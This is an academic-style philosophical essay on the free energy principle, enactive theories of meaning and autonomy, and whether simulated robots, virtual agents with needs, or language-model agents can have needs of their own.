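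The FEP needs the sensory and active variables to form a Markov blanket, and the ban on direct influence doesn't guarantee that they do. For example, if two rooms share a boiler and neither heats the other, their temperatures are still correlated once the boiler's present temperature is known, because both rooms hold heat that the boiler gave off an hour ago. If all three temperatures have equally strong noise and return to rest at a rate of 1, and the boiler acts on each room with a weight of 0.1, the remaining correlation is about 0.0025, which is negligible. With a weight of 1, it is 0.2. Aguilera and colleagues similarly found that the blanket is a fair approximation when influences are very weak, but generally fails when they are stronger.

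The FEP's other requirement is a more serious problem. Mathematicians can split the motion of a noisy system into two parts. One carries the system towards more probable states and counteracts the spreading caused by noise. The other, the solenoidal part, circulates among states without changing their probabilities, like the cat's one-way cycle. In the version of the FEP that Aguilera and colleagues examined, this circulation must not couple the external, sensory, active and internal variables to one another. The FEP's defenders accept a restriction of this kind. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, a reply to an earlier technical critique, lists as a key tenet that the emergence of a Markov blanket under sparse coupling rules out certain solenoidal terms.

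For weak influences and equal noise, the solenoidal coupling between two variables is approximately

*Q*₁₂ = (*σ*²/2)(*c*₁₂ − *c*₂₁)

where *σ*² is the strength of the noise, *c*₁₂ is the weight with which variable 2 influences variable 1, and *c*₂₁ is the weight in the other direction. The coupling disappears only if the two weights are equal. But sensory variables are supposed to influence internal ones without any direct influence in return, and active variables are supposed to influence external ones in the same one-way fashion. To satisfy the requirement, both of these influences have to be zero. What remains is a chain from external to sensory to active to internal variables, in which neighbours pull on each other equally hard in both directions. The senses no longer act directly on the inside, and actions no longer act directly on the world.

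Aguilera and colleagues note that a later version of the FEP permits some solenoidal coupling, for instance between external and sensory variables, but they find similar problems there. That version still rules out one-way influences from sensory to internal variables and from active to external variables.

This result shows that the FEP's derivation excludes the one-way influences that a sensing and acting body seems to need. It doesn't directly test interactional asymmetry, the requirement that an agent itself modulates its coupling with the environment. For example, an animal that looks for food before it runs short of energy changes its relation to its surroundings, and the surroundings don't do the same in return. The weights in a linear system are constants, so nothing in it can modulate its coupling, whether the weights are symmetric or not. Testing modulation would take a nonlinear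 system. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear systems to fare worse, but they leave this to future work and mention that some results on chaotic oscillators suggest the opposite.

### Averages that point the wrong way

Aguilera and colleagues also found a problem that remains even when all the statistical conditions hold. The FEP's derivation describes a system's motion for a given state of its blanket, averaged over every route by which the system could have arrived there. A child on a swing passes the lowest point moving left half the time and right half the time, so the average velocity there is zero, although the swing never stops at that point. To know which way the child is moving, one has to know where the swing has just been.

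In one of their simulations, the predicted and actual courses of the external variables diverged even when the noise was only 0.001 and the agent observed the environment without affecting it. In another example, a system with two variables spiralled in towards a stable point, while its average motion, calculated by the FEP's method, pointed away from that point. This supports the objection from history in a different way, because the average leaves out the system's past.

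### A temporary violation

Kiverstein and colleagues answer the symmetry result by arguing that the sensory and active states of a Markov blanket keep changing as the agent deals with its environment. Given enough time, the system should converge on a NESS. Until then, internal and external states can depend on each other in ways that the blanket condition forbids. They cite *Memory and Markov Blankets* (Parr, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) for the idea that this temporary violation allows memory, and suggest that it should also allow an agent to modulate its relation to the environment.

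The two rooms show why this doesn't follow. Their temperatures are correlated even given the present state of the boiler, which violates the blanket condition, but neither room is modulating anything. A violation allows more correlation, but that doesn't amount to control. The timing is also wrong. A bacterium senses and acts throughout its life, so its asymmetry can't be a temporary departure from a symmetric norm.

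### Idealization and realism

Both replies rely on the same defence. Kiverstein and colleagues say their critics commit the "literalist fallacy" of assuming that the properties of an FEP model must literally belong to the system it represents. In their view, the steady state and the Markov blanket are deliberate distortions. Real organisms can violate these assumptions for a time while conforming to them on average, and a model can still represent their longer-term dynamics accurately.

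Scientists often idealize successfully. A physicist who ignores friction can predict a pendulum's period very well, but can't explain why the pendulum eventually stops, because friction is what stops it. Likewise, an FEP model that assumes a steady state and symmetric influence might give good long-run averages, but it can't explain history and asymmetry, because it has idealized them away. Kiverstein and colleagues want it to model those very features.

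The charge of literalism also misses part of the critics' case. Aguilera and colleagues considered the weaker reading, on which free energy falls only on average, and their spiralling system is a counterexample to it. An approximation that gets the direction of motion wrong is not a useful idealization of that motion. Di Paolo and his co-authors rejected the idealization defence on the grounds that a theory built on the steady state can't be used to determine when the steady state is a good approximation. Some other theory has to do that, and the FEP then loses its claim to be universal.

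Many defenders of the FEP avoid these difficulties by treating it as an instrument for predicting behaviour, not as a description of how organisms are really organized. Kiverstein and colleagues reject this. They hold that sensorimotor autonomy is a real property of agents and that FEP models can represent it truthfully. One can consistently be a realist about autonomy and read the mathematics loosely, just as one can believe in gravity and study it with a frictionless pendulum. But a realist has to say which parts of the model correspond to something real. If the steady state, the blanket and the symmetry are all distortions, it is unclear which part of the model corresponds to autonomy.

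It is also unclear what would count against the model. If every mismatch between an organism and the assumptions is a harmless idealization, no observation could show that the FEP misdescribes agents. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) suggests a method that could help. Researchers could test what influences what by recording a system and its surroundings over time, fitting several dynamical models to the recordings and comparing them. If models with one-way influences consistently fit bacteria better than symmetric ones, a realist should give up the symmetric version, however useful it is for prediction. The same paper is less encouraging about realism itself, since it holds that nobody can observe internal states from outside the blanket, so one can only say that a system looks as if it is inferring.

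### From states to paths

The most promising response to both objections is to drop the steady state. Friston and colleagues do this by assigning probabilities to whole paths instead of to states, and *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) likewise presents a version for paths that does not assume a steady state. A boat drifting down a river to the sea has no steady state, because it never comes back. It does have a most likely path, which is where the current takes it when no gusts interfere. In the equation

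d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *ω*

*f* represents the current and *ω* the gusts. If the gusts have a variance of 2*Γ*, each gust makes the path more improbable by an amount proportional to *ω*²/4*Γ*, so doubling a gust's strength quadruples that amount.

This removes most of the symmetry problem. If the noise in each set of variables is independent, a Markov blanket over paths follows directly from the absence of direct influence between inside and outside. In the example of the two rooms, knowing the boiler's present temperature did not make the rooms independent, but knowing its entire temperature record does, because the rooms then share no unknown past heat. The formulation also allows a one-way loop, in which sensory states influence internal states and internal states influence active ones. Friston and colleagues say that this loop guarantees solenoidal flow.

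For active states to minimize free energy too, random fluctuations in the system's own states must be negligible. Friston and colleagues call such systems "conservative" and think this may describe all large things, since small fluctuations average out. It less obviously describes a bacterium, which tumbles to a random new heading. The weights can also still be fixed, so one-way influence does not amount to an agent modulating its own coupling.

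Friston and colleagues then define "strange" particles, whose actions affect their internal states only through the senses or the outside world. These particles appear to infer their own actions, which Friston and colleagues call apparent autonomy or agency. In their example, a fish seems to an observer to be hunting for food, but in the fish's own model of the world, it is being carried through the water in a way that happens to deliver food to its mouth. This is quite different from the enactive agent, which regulates its surroundings to keep itself going.

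The objection from history is only partly answered. Probabilities no longer have to stay constant, so a frog that never returns to being a tadpole is no longer a problem in itself. But the flow *f* still has to stay fixed over the period in question, and slow changes in it are acceptable only because that period is short enough. Learning to drive is more like a change in the flow than a movement along it, and Friston and colleagues leave such changes for other work. They also list as an open question whether self-production could be a slow process of building blankets.

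Dropping the steady state also makes it harder to use the FEP to determine what is good for a system. In the older version, states outside the attracting set were at least often dangerous. In the new one, a system's most likely path can be harmful, as the boat's is if there is a waterfall downstream. Yet Friston and colleagues write that the most likely paths can be read as the system's "preferred trajectories".

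## Modelling an agent and building one

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese end *The Problem of Meaning* with an objection to their own main example, a simulated bacterium. The bacterium exists only in a computer and does not exchange matter or energy with its surroundings to stay in existence, so it may model autonomy without being autonomous. A computer model of digestion does not digest anything, but a computer model of an adding machine does add. Kiverstein and colleagues leave open whether simulating autonomy is more like simulating digestion or simulating addition.

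Kiverstein and colleagues argue informally that the FEP can describe agents. They are more tentative about whether it can help engineers design them, writing that it "could potentially serve as a modeling technique" for building agents on enactive principles. They are inconsistent about whether an agent designed this way would have needs and goals of its own. In the body of the paper they say that the simulated bacterium exhibits adaptivity and a minimal form of agency, but in the conclusion they allow that it may have neither autonomy nor adaptivity.

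The objection could also undermine their choice of habits over metabolism. If autonomy requires a material body that produces itself, focusing on habits doesn't avoid the difficulty of building one. If autonomy doesn't require such a body, a habit in a simulated robot could be as genuine as one in a metal robot.

### Being and doing

Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, raised a stronger objection, which Kiverstein and colleagues summarize but do not answer. An organism exists because of what it does, and this gives it goals of its own. A simulated agent's existence does not depend on what it does in this way, so it can only act as if it had goals. If the simulation is also deterministic, its rules and starting conditions fix everything the agent does, which leaves nothing for meaning to influence. Froese and Taguchi conclude that meaning can make a difference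 to an agent only if the agent's interaction with its surroundings is partly indeterminate.

The premise about being and doing holds for the simulated bacterium, which would go on existing if it never ran or tumbled. It holds less clearly for Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot, whose habits last only as long as the robot performs them. Froese and Taguchi could answer that a habit persists because a computer keeps updating it, and that the computer would run just as well without it. A real bacterium also depends on things it does not make, such as sugar, but nothing outside it computes its next state. This is a good reason to doubt that anything existing only in software is an agent, but not to doubt artificial agents in general.

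The premise about determinism is weaker. Even a deterministic bacterium could swim towards sugar when it was short of energy and ignore sugar when it was not. Its behaviour would then depend on what sugar meant for it at the time. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, would not accept this as a role for meaning. They use the example of Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to, and also because a process in his brain sets off the climbing. If the brain process is enough to cause the climbing, they argue, his wanting contributes nothing. They think that identifying the wanting with the process comes close to eliminating the wanting. But the wanting could be the brain process and still cause the climbing, just as the heat of a stove is the motion of its molecules and still burns a hand.

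Indeterminacy would not help Sid anyway, because it can give meaning a role only if meaning changes the odds. Suppose that physics settles only that his brain has a 70% chance of sending him up the hill. If his wanting can't change that figure, it has no more of a role than it had under determinism. Similarly, the simulated bacterium tumbles to random headings, and its designers could draw these from radioactive decay instead of an algorithm. The simulation would no longer be deterministic, but the bacterium's behaviour would look the same and nothing new would matter to it.

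### Irruption theory

Froese (2023) has since argued, in *Irruption Theory*, that the enactive approach has mostly explained why organisms have values and has paid much less attention to how values change what organisms do. He starts from three axioms: an agent's motivations make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour, nobody can measure how they do so, and that material basis does not fully determine the behaviour. Motivation should therefore appear in scientists' measurements as extra unpredictability, which Froese calls an irruption.

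Entropy measures unpredictability. If a bacterium has a 10% chance of tumbling at every step, regardless of what it did before, the entropy of its behaviour is 0.47 bits per step. If the chance rises to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Irruption theory predicts that entropy in an organism's physiology increases in this way when the organism is striving for something, and holds that physiology alone could not fully predict the increase. Froese and colleagues also propose a "Participation Criterion" for any theory of purpose, which requires that purposeful behaviour in principle differ measurably from behaviour without a purpose.

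In this theory, the amount of chance depends on the agent's motivation. The body then amplifies small irruptions into larger fluctuations, and its organization turns these into suitable behaviour. But this means the content of the motivation plays little part in determining what the agent does. Wanting to climb the hill and wanting to sit down would both enter Sid's nervous system as noise, and the organization of his body would have to turn the noise into climbing or sitting. Froese and colleagues themselves say that striving cannot directly control the difference it makes.

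Froese cites evidence that links action, cognition and consciousness to higher neural entropy. This fits the theory, but a brain might also become less predictable for ordinary reasons, such as more varied input. Froese and colleagues treat purpose as a "hypothesis of last resort" for differences without an observed physiological cause, so each cause that physiologists discover leaves less for purpose to explain. *Irruption and Absorption*, a later paper on the theory, makes a more specific prediction that experiments could count against. Action should add differences to bodily processes and perception should absorb them, with opposite effects on how variable those processes are.

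The theory is hard for an engineer to use. Adding noise to a machine is easy, but making the amount of noise depend on a motivation that nobody can measure directly is not. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* notes that the three axioms together come close to a libertarian view of free will, on which prior causes do not determine what an agent chooses. An engineer who doesn't hold that view has little reason to think that a machine needs indeterminacy for anything to matter to it.

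### Habits, bodies and chemistry

If the organization of behaviour is enough for meaning, engineers should build robots that acquire habits and protect them, including habits that nobody specified in advance. An FEP model of such a robot would have to derive the robot's preferences from its habits, so that neglecting a habit raised its expected free energy.

If meaning requires a body that maintains itself, the robot needs different hardware. Several other articles in the collection that includes *The Problem of Meaning* take this direction. Safron, Hipólito and Clark (2023) introduce the collection in *Bio A.I*. Lee and Calvo suggest that "growbots", robots modelled on plants, should play a more active part in getting the matter and energy they need to preserve themselves. Harrison and colleagues argue that cognition depends on the soft, active materials that carry it out, so engineers can't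 treat the body as mere hardware for a program.

A machine that needs energy is precarious only if failure destroys something that recharging would not bring back. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, which looks adaptive, but a flat battery does it no lasting harm. A machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts would meet the condition. EcoBot-III, a robot that *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* cites, gets its power by digesting food. But living microbes do the digesting, and the robot does not rebuild the rest of its body.

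Another option is to build the agent out of chemistry. Terrence Deacon's "autogen" is a theoretical model in which some molecules catalyse each other's production and others assemble into a shell. Each process creates conditions that the other needs, so the autogen has something like operational closure. Froese and colleagues object that it tends to become inert and stays that way until something outside restarts it. In that state it is more like the salt crystal in a jar than the bacterium. A chemical agent would have to keep working to exist, and start some of that work itself.

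Building agents from chemicals would suit Froese and Taguchi, since molecules supply noise without a programmer having to add it. It would suit engineers less well, because the more an agent's needs come from its own chemistry, the less its makers can decide what those needs will be.

### A virtual body with three needs

A group in South Africa is trying to give an agent needs without giving it a physical body. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an active inference agent that has to meet three competing needs to "survive" in a virtual world. The agent keeps these needs separate instead of adding them into one total. Solms and colleagues explain why with the example of an animal in a burning building. If 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation made 16/20 of "total need", the animal could lower the total by avoiding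 the flames and still suffocate. The agent infers which need is most pressing, given the opportunities around it, and then chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy.

This improves on the simulated bacterium, which always preferred the same thing, because whether an object is worth approaching now depends on the state of the agent's body. Solms and colleagues say they designed the agent to have "skin in the game", which language models lack. An agent that is wrong about how to meet its needs moves towards "its own oblivion", whereas a language model's mistakes don't affect its survival.

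But a simulated need is not precariousness in the enactive sense. When the virtual body fails, the agent's run ends only because the programmers made survival depend on the body. If they removed that dependence, the same program could go on planning for a body that had already failed. Nobody can remove a bacterium's dependence on its body. Solms and colleagues also put the body outside the agent's Markov blanket, and the simulator sends the agent observations of its body and receives actions in return. The body at risk is therefore separate from the agent that is supposed to care about it, whereas an enactive agent is the body that keeps itself going. Since the program "runs the same way, every single time it is started", its makers could also replay any death exactly.

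Solms and colleagues expect critics to object that they programmed the agent's goals. They reply that evolution programmed ours, and that addiction can hijack a human reward signal too. This is a fair answer to the objection that a designed need can't be genuine. But it does not address precariousness, which depends on what happens when a need goes unmet rather than on where the need came from.

They have a better answer to Froese and Taguchi's worry about determinism. The agent never has direct access to the state of its body or world, so it has to choose under uncertainty even though the program is deterministic. From the agent's perspective the choice is open, and its estimate of its needs affects what it does. Froese and Taguchi would presumably say that the computation still fully explains the agent's behaviour, but one could say the same of the chemistry in a bacterium.

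Solms and colleagues' main claim is about feeling, which goes beyond meaning as Kiverstein and colleagues define it. One test for feeling in animals is whether they return to a place where they received a drug, such as cocaine, that has no nutritional value. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would behave the same way if signals that used to accompany the satisfaction of a need became misleading. They have not reported the experiment, and they accept that passing the test would not settle whether the agent has feelings, because an agent with a faulty sensor and no feelings could pass it too. They base their claim on the mechanism instead.

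### Is survival necessary?

Solms and colleagues rely on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does rather than what it is made of. They point out that even Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness, allows that robots could have real, non-biological needs for energy and repair. But the passage they quote from Seth is about "physically embodied robots", so his concession does not extend to a virtual body.

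A bolder functionalist would drop the survival requirement and say that things matter to an agent if it has stable preferences that govern what it notices, learns and does. Human behaviour gives this view some support, since people plant trees they will not live to see fully grown, and some give their lives for others. Froese reports a related complaint that the enactive approach ties values so closely to self-production that it struggles to explain concern for others. Enactivists can reply that people maintain social identities and habits as well as bodies. But if they count any lasting commitment as an identity to maintain, they have accepted most of the functionalist's view.

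Chess engines pose a problem for the functionalist. A chess engine prefers winning, treats some positions as better than others and concentrates on the moves that matter, yet losing does not seem to be bad for it. The functionalist must either accept that losing is bad for the engine or find a further condition that the engine does not meet. That condition might be having competing needs, as the agent built by Solms and colleagues does, but a programmer could give a chess engine several competing goals without making defeat any worse for it. Self-maintenance at least explains the difference between the engine and a bacterium. It may not be the only possible explanation, and the example of the trees suggests that it does not account for everything that matters to people.

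### Language-model agents

*The Problem of Meaning* appeared in June 2022 and does not discuss agents built on language models, which now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To fix a bug in a program with ten thousand files, such an agent has to find the few files that matter, anticipate the side effects of a change and stop checking at some point. Dennett's robots failed at this kind of task, but these agents do it without a metabolism and apparently without anything to lose.

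This is strong evidence that a system can pick out what is relevant without having needs of its own. An enactivist could say that the model learned what is relevant from text written by people who did have needs. That is probably true, but the model still finds the fault. Kiverstein and colleagues treated relevance and meaning as one problem, but engineers have made great progress on relevance without taking the enactive approach.

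A language model does not have needs, because it is not precarious. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a file that lasts whether or not anyone runs it. Training may use the model's own output, but the weights do not decay when the model stops working. An agent may change its plan because it is running out of time, but it does not cease to exist when time runs out, and its task usually comes from a user. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks", has no norms of its own and only partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. An agent that works by itself for a day, opening files and running tests, meets that condition better than a chatbot that waits for each message, but it has no better claim to norms of its own.

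Language models can form something like a habit. Once a model has repeated a phrase several times, it may become more likely to repeat it again. The phrase has this influence only while it remains in the text the model is processing, so the loop sustains itself through repetition and would fade without it. Yet there is no reason to think the phrase matters to the model. Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy can say that a single habit is too little, or that the model does nothing to protect the loop. Either way, a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is not enough to make something matter to a system.

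Froese has moved towards a more generous view of language models. Durt, Froese and Fuchs denied in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use* that fluent text shows understanding or sentience. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered* (2025), Froese argues that enactivists must accept either that language models are sense-makers without living bodies or that their command of language does not require sense-making. He accepts the first option and calls them a "novel non-biological form of sense-maker". He thinks the second would undermine the idea that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

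A person may find the way home by remembering how the walk felt, and a satellite navigation system may find the same route by calculation. The machine's success does not show that the memory was useless to the person. So the second option remains open, and it fits the enactive criteria better, since language models do not produce themselves under precarious conditions.

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, including Froese, look for a kind of precariousness in the models. On an ordinary computer, rounding makes (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The processors that run a large model may add numbers in a different order each time, and the network can amplify the tiny differences until it produces different words. Karelin and colleagues suggest that such runs are unrepeatable and in that sense "mortal", and that this may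 be one way language models are resolving the problem of meaning.

Froese and Taguchi concede that indeterminism is not sufficient, and propose a test: if one can remove the randomness without affecting the system's behaviour, the randomness was not doing anything constructive. Language models may well fail this test, since Karelin and colleagues say the main drawback of deterministic algorithms is that they are slower. The order of the additions may also depend on hardware timing that programmers can't predict but physics might still determine, and this kind of unpredictability would not satisfy Froese and Taguchi. Even if a conversation can't be repeated, that is a weak kind of mortality, because anyone with the weights can start another one.

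A harder case for the enactive criteria would be a language-model agent that had to earn the money for its own servers, with no backup copy and nobody willing to rescue it. Its work would pay for the computing that made the work possible, and if the money ran out, the agent would be lost for good. If it also detected its balance falling and changed its behaviour in time, it would seem to be adaptive. It would not make its own hardware, but Kiverstein and colleagues have already accepted habits in place of metabolism. They would have to either grant that a bank balance can give a machine needs of its own or explain what a living body adds.
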